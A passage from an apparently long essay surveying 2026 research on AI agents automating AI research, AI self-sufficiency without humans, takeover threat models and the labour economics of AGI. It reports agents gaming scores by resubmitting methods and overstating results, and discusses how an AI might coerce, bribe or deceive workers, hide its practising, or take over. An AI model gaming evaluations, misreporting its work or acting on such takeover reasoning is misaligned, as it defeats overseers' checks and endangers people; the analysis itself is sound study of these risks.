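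The score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that a method closed. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

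The researchers had a serious handicap, because they couldn't test a method and improve it. They had one attempt, with no feedback, while each team of agents had about 150 and saw the result of each. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents should search for promising methods and people should refine them.

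The researchers also tested whether the agents needed human guidance. In thirty runs, the agents had to implement a researcher's idea before trying anything else, and in another thirty they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, so for problems like these, a researcher's suggestion apparently gave the agents no advantage. But people had still chosen the ten problems, built the tests, kept one test hidden and written the rules, and without that work the agents would have had no goal.

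Agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try for a better score by chance. Sol and Fable used the same trick in Epoch's test. At Anthropic, an automated monitor caught it, and none of the cheating attempts became a winning method.

Another trial was closer to ordinary AI development. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. Both figures cover only the ten problems, so they don't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

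Success on a measurable problem doesn't always carry over to the next one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The Decoder reports that on new tasks, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the possible gain in mathematics but only 47% in computer code. Anthropic acknowledged that it had picked a problem well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success.

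### Apples within reach

An automatic score seems to help agents most when attempts are quick and there are still easy improvements to find. Anthropic's agents started with small models that had a lot wrong with them, and could test an idea in half an hour. The agents in InnovationEval were also scored by a computer, but they had to improve on a strong method that people had already worked hard on. InnovationEval therefore doesn't quite fit the common summary of results like these, which is that agents do well when a computer can check the answer and badly when somebody has to judge it.

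*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) turns this into a simple model. Tom Cunningham, who also worked on the 9% estimate, and Manish Shetty wrote it at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. They compare an AI agent to a short robot that helps a person pick apples. The robot is cheap and quick but can't reach the top of the tree.

share of apples left = h·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

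Here h is the share of the apples that the robot can reach. The amounts spent on people and on agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A measure how fast each kind of spending finds unpicked apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first part of the sum, which counts the low apples, so only people can pick the high apples, however large x_A gets.

Suppose a robot can reach 60% of the apples in an orchard, and a person picks half of whatever is left each month. The robot picks its 60% in a day and can do no more. The person has picked only half the apples after one month but three-quarters after two, more than the robot. If the person works for a month before the robot arrives, half the apples remain, and the robot picks three-fifths of those. That leaves 20% of the apples, compared with 40% if the robot had worked alone. A second robot would add nothing. The person continues to halve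 the remainder each month.

An agent can make a real advance and still be unable to replace anyone, because doing a week of a researcher's work in an afternoon doesn't mean it can do two weeks' work in two afternoons. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but the agents then got stuck.

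Their best example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new way of adjusting the model's weights during training, saved 21%, and companies have since used it in models with a trillion parameters. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1% each, for example by replacing slow pieces of code with faster standard ones. In a similar project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to work on a small model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, all of which Karpathy had missed when he worked on the same code himself. Together, those changes made training 11% faster.

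The model can't be used to predict which parts of research are within an agent's reach, because it defines a low apple as one that the agent can pick. Cunningham and Shetty guess that prompting methods are within reach, since they are easy to try, and that the main training of large models mostly isn't, since it takes so long to learn whether a change worked. They also leave out that a human discovery often creates new low apples. For example, after someone invents a new kind of component, agents can spend a weekend tuning it.

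A company whose AI agents can make only the easier research advances should spend on agents first and on people once those advances run out. When a better agent arrives, it can make all the advances within its new abilities, leaving people with the harder problems. Whether agents could keep improving themselves without people depends on how many advances are just beyond their current abilities. Nobody can tell in advance how many there are, so the need for human researchers could last a long time or disappear within a few generations of models.

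### Whether the gap is closing

AI is quickly closing the gap with humans in engineering. According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents run by the company Prime Intellect had exceeded the human baseline in a version of the same training contest by May 2026. OpenAI's agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January at several levels of difficulty. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast, and say the latest models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

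The closest outside look at a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the test scores put the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that it drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

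The work still left to people could be the bottleneck, so doubling the speed doesn't mean they have become half as necessary. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Agents were already strong on those tasks.

Some forecasters expect the rest to follow soon. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, drastically shortened the group's forecasts. The contributing forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress by a large amount. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave at most a 50% chance that such a system would exist by the start of 2029. The new forecasts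 rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory. If that acceleration comes mostly from work with clear answers, it may be weak evidence of how soon agents will learn when to abandon an idea.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, think it reveals very little. Both took part in the shadow evaluations. They accept that agents will speed up narrow work, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. They also concede that AI may be able to improve itself without the kind of open-ended research they tested. A company might make a great deal of progress by trying thousands of small changes and keeping whatever raises the score.

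Agents could also learn judgement through practice. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, it would provide an automatic score for open-ended work, and developers could train agents against that score. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Running the same reviewers on a mix of strong and weak papers would be an easy way to test whether they can tell the difference, and the result would be better evidence about the future of human researchers than another speedup figure.

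As of late 2026, agents can carry out much of the work in AI research, but people still decide what the research is for and whether it has succeeded. There is good evidence, though from few trials, that agents are bad at judging their own work. There is less evidence that they are bad at choosing questions, because people have mostly chosen the questions themselves.

### Past work and present work

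Anthropic's agents gained nothing from a researcher's suggestion, partly because they could already draw on published human research. Every run began with a survey of that research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. They tried this only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Of the methods that the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% followed an approach that people had published in 2023.

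AI research can rely on work people have already done without needing them to do more. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. The proof depended on that work, but it would still have been possible if the mathematicians who did the work had all since retired.

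The dispute over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is harder to classify. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

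If Buckmaster is right, the agents needed an idea that people were still working on, so the choice of method came from current human work. The agents found the method themselves if OpenAI is right, and needed people only for the mathematics already in print. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and proved, relying heavily on AI, that the speeds can become infinite with no outside force. So at least one of the year's most important proofs came from people and machines working together, in the sort of partnership Good had described.

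Buckmaster and Alpöge could have kept their idea to themselves before it was published, but an author has no control over an idea once it is in print.

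## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

AI that could do all of its own research would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which people help to supply. Without people, it could still use the research they had published, but power stations wouldn't run for long without staff.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a test in January 2026 for when that dependence would end. AI is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely with the chips, factories and robots that already existed.

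### If everyone dropped dead

To keep running without people, AI systems would need robots to operate the power stations and the grid, maintain the data centers, and replace worn-out parts. Robots would also have to run the factories that make those parts and repair the machines inside them.

Making more copies is harder. For a while the systems could fit more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but once those improvements ran out, they would need new chips. In Cotra's outline, robots would mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto them with lithography machines, and build the buildings and power sources for the finished chips. To keep growing, the systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.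 Cotra thinks the hardware might eventually consist of microscopic machines that multiply like bacteria.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive on its own, including self-repair, spare parts and a lasting energy supply. He concluded that developing them could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. He drew up the list with ChatGPT's help and got the difficulty ratings by asking several chatbots, so his time estimate is not very reliable.

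Whether AI passes Cotra's test depends on what people have handed over to machines as well as on what AI can do. For example, an AI system might be able to run a power station through robots, but human crews might still do the work because nobody had bought the robots. If the crews died, the AI would have to get robots built and working before the grid failed.

Cotra considers this an advantage of the test. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people could be replaced.

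### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for Understanding AI, debated the question in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably keep going for centuries. Lee thinks her timeline is far too short. He gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving, with a median of fifty years.

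Lee's general reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee knows of no missing breakthrough that would explain this, and suspects that the need for repairs and human labour, along with thin profits, has slowed their spread.

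The two also disagree about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, which the many touch sensors in a human hand help people control. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to collect the right training data. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to supplement cameras.

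There is some evidence that AI can help improve the software that controls robots. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes an Nvidia project in which coding agents do this with real robots. The robots sat idle part of the time while the agents read logs and fixed code, and adding robots made this worse. Progress could be much slower if better robot hands require a new research idea. Brooks estimates that such ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, which is at least as long as Cotra's decade. His estimate is based on research done by people, and AI might shorten that time.

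Robots' poor hands might matter less if the robots were cheap and reliable. Lee concedes that people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. He would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

The number of humanoid robots is rising rapidly. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Another firm counted 19,100. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as over 38,000.

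At that pace, the total for 2026 would be around 50,000 robots. Ten doublings would raise annual production to about 50 million. That would take ten years if production doubled every year and five if it quadrupled. But according to HumanoidMegaHub, most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Greeting visitors doesn't require the skills needed to repair a substation, so these sales don't yet show that the robots can replace workers in the industries AI depends on.

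### Elbows and waffles

Lee is more worried about repairs than about manufacturing. Manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth having. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself.

Even if money didn't matter, robots would have to last long enough to build their own replacements. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours of robot work to build a robot, including mining the materials and generating the electricity. A robot that wears out after 5,000 hours can build two and a half replacements. If robots wore out after 1,000 hours, each could build only half a replacement, and the robot population would die out even if every robot were as skilled as a person.

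Chip factories raise a different difficulty, because much of what their staff know is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. Alternatively, Cotra says, AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

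An AI that lost its human experts would have to relearn their job by trial and error, and however quickly it could think, it would have to wait for each test wafer to be made. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States explains that a single wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and that a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Nobody can simulate all of this well enough to skip the test runs. Factories making the most advanced chips have historically needed one to two years of such adjustments.

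Cotra's first reply depends on whether automating the work pays. Collier suggested that a chip factory without staff would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because if the machines didn't run any faster, the factory would save only the wages of a few thousand workers. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and trained staff are hard to find outside Taiwan.

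The Samsung engineer supports Lee on this point. Advanced chip factories already run automatically except for maintenance and repair, and the engineer compares them to a giant automatic waffle oven with one person beside it in case something breaks. New technicians can start entry-level work after eight to ten weeks of training and fully qualify in about two years. Employers would find it easier to train more of them than to build robots that never confuse two similar seals, a mistake that could cause enormous losses. Technicians also cost little compared with the factory, so its owner has no urgent reason to replace them.

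Most of the world's work might end up divided between specialised machines and people. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as unloading a self-driving truck or carrying boxes of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. These machines would complement the people working beside them. Lee's examples of the last 1% include climbing telephone poles and pulling cables through crawl spaces. Such jobs are spread around the world, and if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

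Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these odd jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code at around the same time. But she still needs to account for Lee's point that companies automate to save money, and none of them is trying to make AI able to survive human extinction. As long as it is cheaper to hire someone for the last 1%, AI could remain dependent on people for years after self-sufficiency became technically possible. Cotra's forecast is more plausible if production grows so quickly that employers can't find enough people, since they would then have a good reason to automate the last 1% too.

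Cotra also gives some weight to a route without humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find a solution like this eventually, but that finding it might take decades.

### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee agrees, but neither has counted. Cotra would like someone to go through the whole supply chain, record what people and machines do at each step, and track how many people could die without affecting the AI.

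If AI needed ten million people to keep it running in January and a thousand in December, it would not be self-sufficient in either month. But ten million people in many countries would be hard to threaten or deceive all at once, and a strike by a fraction of them could cause serious trouble. An AI, or a government using one, might be able to bribe or coerce a thousand. Cotra thinks this matters for judging whether AI could take over, because a few willing defectors could be enough once AI needs so few people.

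People are also less important to AI if their work requires little knowledge. Cotra asked Lee to imagine workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which AI tells them what to do. If AI needs people only for physical work, it can replace one who refuses with almost anyone else, but an engineer who alone understands a machine is harder to replace. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society of workers like this a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra finds it plausible that robots could do nearly all the physical work with only thousands of people.

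The answer also depends on how much AI there is to sustain. Keeping every data centre in the world running takes an enormous industry, but a few thousand chips powered by solar panels would need much less until the chips wore out.

### Factories that build factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how the need for human labour might disappear in an industrial explosion, which is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, but it would take years to manufacture millions of copies of even a perfect robot.

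| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People | About tenfold, once |
| Robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks |

In the first stage, people do physical work with guidance from AI. They wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them as they work and coordinates whole factories. Office workers whose jobs AI has taken over join them. *Would you take a job making humanoid robots for an AGI?*, by Super AGI, quotes a similar passage from an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, in which car factories switch to making humanoid robots and workers are "more valuable for their hands than their heads". The robots would later replace these workers.

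Davidson and Hadshar get the tenfold gain by multiplying three numbers. The best workers in a firm are up to twice as productive as the average, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10.

Multiplying these numbers overstates the gain. Some of the best firms presumably do well because they employ the best workers, so the first two numbers partly overlap. Firms also differ in their equipment, which advice through an earpiece can't change. And doubling the number of people in a factory doesn't double its output if they have to share the same machines. A threefold or fourfold gain would still be large, and it would need no new robots.

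For robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar ask how long machines would take to produce their own value in new machines:

doubling time = value of the machines and buildings ÷ value they produce in a year

American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value, a rate at which the capital could double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think clever AI management could make this two to four times faster. They expect the slow construction of complex factories to have a smaller effect, and the savings from running day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human labour. Overall, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

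Their other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works around the clock, which makes it three times as productive, and AI directs it as well as the best workers, which doubles its productivity again. It therefore does work worth $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to one or two years to account for the cost of new factories and the added expense of building them quickly. They then halve the estimate because part of a robot's cost is human thinking, which AI would replace.

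The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both reach a doubling time of a year only after large adjustments that Davidson and Hadshar estimated by judgement. One method leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers with ore and electricity, which generally need more capital than factories for each dollar of value they produce. The other bases the robot's imaginary salary on what employers pay when workers are scarce, which might fall once robots are plentiful. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note, and the appendix that sets out the two methods ends with a doubling time of "a few years". A thousandfold increase in robots takes ten doublings, so it would take thirty years rather than ten if each doubling took three years instead of one.

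Growth in the number of robots could speed up, because goods usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and robots become twice as easy to make after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years if robots had not become easier to make.

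This assumes that everything robots need gets cheaper as quickly as the robots do. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment that doesn't keep up could hold back the rest, and chip factories are an obvious candidate. The Samsung engineer guesses that even with capable humanoid robots, production of advanced chips would grow by 17–18% a year instead of 14% over the next two or three years. At that rate, production would take more than four years to double. The engineer was considering AI that does office work at ten times human speed, which is well short of superintelligence. Superintelligence might speed things up more, but the concrete in new factories would still need about a month to reach full strength. Robots need chips, so a robot population that doubled every year would soon run short unless older, simpler chips were good enough.

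The argument for the third stage relies on an analogy with animals. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that in good conditions a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. These animals have brains, so a machine that copies itself quickly doesn't have to be as simple as a bacterium. But a rat only has to make another rat, from food that other living things have made. A machine that replaced human industry would also have to make chips and power stations, and we can't infer from animals how quickly anything could do that.

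More chips would speed up AI research, so industrial growth and AI progress could accelerate each other. People would be needed only until robots could do all the remaining physical work.

### Killing the maintenance crew

Some people find AI's dependence on people reassuring. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would also kill itself. It was responding to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described losing a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts says that if that happened today, nobody would be left who could run the grid or replace advanced chips, which last about five to seven years.

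An AI might teach itself to do the experts' jobs, but AI Impacts says it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would notice it practising, since a chip factory is much harder to hide than an intention. It might instead enslave the experts or persuade them to help, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. If the AI didn't care about surviving, it probably wouldn't have long-term goals, which are the usual explanation for why it would want to kill people.

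An AI that needed people to keep it running might be unable to kill them all. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need, including the ability to keep running without human support. A plague would leave some isolated communities alive, so to kill everyone, the AI would have to keep working after society had collapsed.

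The argument is good against sudden extinction in the near future, but it gets weaker as automation advances, and the protection ends once AI is self-sufficient. AI Impacts relies on people noticing when an AI practises running its own supply chain. If Cotra is right, companies will pay for this practice and advertise the results, and most people would see a chip factory with no staff as good business rather than a warning.

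Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect people to lose their usefulness completely. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a person who teams up with a chess program now makes it play worse. The partnership that Good described turned out this way. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that people would survive only if a superintelligence still found them useful or cared about them. That may be too strong, since an AI could also leave people alone because they were no trouble, but being useful would protect people only while they remained useful.

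Even while AI depends on people, that dependence protects them less than it might seem to. Cotra thinks AI could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Slaveholders depended on slaves, which gave them a reason to keep slaves alive but not to free them. An AI also wouldn't need everyone. A workforce of tens of millions would be about 1% of humanity. Those workers would need farmers and doctors of their own, but an AI could still lose a large part of the population without losing its workforce.

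However, force may work badly on experts. dnhkng argues in *Silicon Leash* that an AI can't extract unwritten knowledge from people who won't cooperate, and would therefore depend on willing chipmakers for at least a decade. But coercion has sometimes produced skilled work, as when Stalin's government made imprisoned engineers design aircraft. An AI with plenty of money could also pay people well, and they might never learn that their employer was an AI.

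The argument also assumes that the AI knows what it needs. The agents that Owen and Bye tested overstated their own results. An AI that made the same mistake about its ability to run a power grid might kill everyone even though it still needed them, and then shut down a few weeks later.

A more careful AI might still take the risk, because people might switch it off or build a rival while it waited. It also wouldn't need to be self-sufficient at first if existing supplies could keep it running until it was. Solar panels last for decades, and humanity would leave behind a great many computers. A reader of the AI Impacts essay objects that it overlooks such partial solutions. They would help only an AI that already had enough working robots to connect the panels and salvage the computers, so for now the objection has limited force.

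People could try to prolong AI's dependence on them, for example by requiring human crews to maintain the power stations. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay self-sufficient AI to keep its bargaining power, but warns that this could entrench a conflict with any AI that was trying to survive. If robots did the repairs more cheaply, a country that kept its human crews would also pay more for electricity than a neighbour that had replaced them.

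## What human labour would earn once AI can do every job

A repair crew that loses its job to cheaper robots might win it back by accepting lower pay. So even if AI could do every job, people could probably still find work. The important question is what that work would pay, and economists' answers range from more than today's wages to too little to buy food.

### The doctor and the engineer

People who expect human work to survive usually cite comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less other work than someone else would. The economics blogger Noah Smith illustrates it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion essay he reissued with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment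 worth only $200. To complete the example, suppose the doctor could do $50 of engineering in the same time.

| Who does what | Total value |
|---|---|
| AI does the engineering, the person sees the patient | $2,000 + $200 = $2,200 |
| AI sees the patient, the person does the engineering | $1,000 + $50 = $1,050 |

The person should see the patient, even though AI is five times better at it, because the compute has something better to do.

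Now suppose the doctor's appointment is worth $2 and her engineering 50 cents. The total is $2,002 if she sees the patient and $1,000.50 if she does the engineering, so she should still see the patient, but she can't live on $2 an hour. Comparative advantage depends on the ratio between someone's output in one job and in another, and a person can have a favourable ratio while being nearly useless at both. *on comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

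Smith's example also shows that the doctor's pay has a limit. Her $200 appointment is worth a fifth of the AI's, so a patient could replace her with a fifth of the compute the AI uses for an appointment. While the full amount can earn $2,000 in engineering, a fifth of it costs $400, so she can charge $200. If compute became so plentiful that its best remaining use was worth $500, a fifth of it would cost $100, and she could charge no more than that.

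### People or compute

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out this limit for a whole economy. Restrepo, who teaches at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, starts with the idea that either people or computers can do any kind of work:

work done = L + Q/α

L is the number of hours people work on a job, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. If α is 10 for translation, 50 units of compute do as much translating as a person does in five hours. For physical jobs, Q also includes the energy machines use.

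Restrepo assumes that the world has artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that α is finite for every job. That is, people know how to do every job with computers, though some jobs may take so much compute that nobody bothers to automate them. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to grow for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, science, deliveries and national defence. The economy can grow forever without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, literature, design, customer support and, he suspects, academic economics.

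In the long run, AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries and AI did everything else. As compute grew, factories would produce more goods but the number of drivers would stay the same, so the value of one more delivery would keep rising. Because a delivery takes a finite amount of compute, it would eventually be worth using AI to make some of them. AI may never do supplementary work, such as writing novels. People might enjoy having more novels, but a shortage of novelists wouldn't limit electricity production, and the compute might always be more valuable elsewhere.

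In Restrepo's model, AI is certain to do the important jobs, but humans may keep some of the unimportant ones indefinitely.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage need not keep AI out of any essential work, even if people specialise in one part of it, because trade theory does not require both sides to specialise. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the small country may make only cheese while the large one makes cheese and everything else. The large country's costs then set the price of cheese.

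### The ceiling on wages

Suppose AI does some of every job. An hour of a person's work then saves α units of compute, which can do something else. If each extra unit of compute adds A to the economy's output, the hour is worth

wage = A × α

and competing employers would pay about that much. If replacing a cook for an hour takes 10 units of compute, and each unit adds $3 to output, the cook earns $30. People who can do several jobs earn most in the one that takes the most compute to replace.

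A cook in a restaurant that hasn't switched to AI can't earn more than AI would cost to do the same work, because the owner would then save money by switching. Such cooks generally earn less than that. There are already enough of them to keep their wages below the cost of AI, which is why AI hasn't replaced them.

If H is the amount of compute it would take to replace everybody, total output is

output = A × (Q + H)

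where Q is now all the compute in the economy. Output grows as Q grows, but H stays where it is. When compute doubles, output nearly doubles once Q is much larger than H, and the cook still earns $30. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work, can be no higher than

H / (Q + H)

and this falls towards zero.

Restrepo gives estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain. With roughly 10 billion people, the combined computing capacity of human brains, H, is between 10^26 and 10^28. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 today and says it might reach 10^54 in the very long run.

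| Total compute (calculations per second) | Highest possible labour share if a brain does 10^16 | If a brain does 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (today) | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| 10^26 | 50% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 1% | 50% |
| 10^30 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10^54 | 1 part in 10^28 | 1 part in 10^26 |

The ceiling on the labour share does not constrain it at present, because all the world's computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. That could change within a few decades. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) reports that the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If all computing grew that fast, the ceiling would fall to 50% in 14 to 19 years and to 1% about five and a half years later.

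*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune report on Restrepo's work, gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined. If that were right, labour's share could be at most 0.1% already.

Wages can be high even if labour's share of total income is small. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, compares people in an economy full of robots to Italians, who earn a small part of the world's income but are better off than they would be if Italy were the only country.

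Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. Output then grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β again stands for how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 1, output would grow twice as fast as compute. Growth still doesn't explode, because Restrepo treats the growth of compute as given, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume that extra output can be used to buy more chips.

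### Richer but not missed

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as the rest, moved to an island without AGI and worked in the old way. They would produce as much as they used to. If the AGI economy had been paying them less than that, total output would rise when they left, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone as well as possible. So they must have been earning at least as much as before. Restrepo concludes that AGI would change the value of human skills without making them obsolete.

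He nevertheless ends his paper by saying that we would not be missed. If half of all workers stopped work today, the economy would collapse, but if labour's share of income were 0.01%, losing half of them would reduce output by about 0.005%. An individual cook would still be worth hiring, but total output would barely fall if every cook quit. People could still contribute to production, but they would have little bargaining power.

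The prediction of higher wages applies only to workers' total wages. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the supply of buildings and tools has grown to match the larger workforce. If their skills are different, existing workers gain as a group, but those whose skills are closest to the immigrants' can lose.

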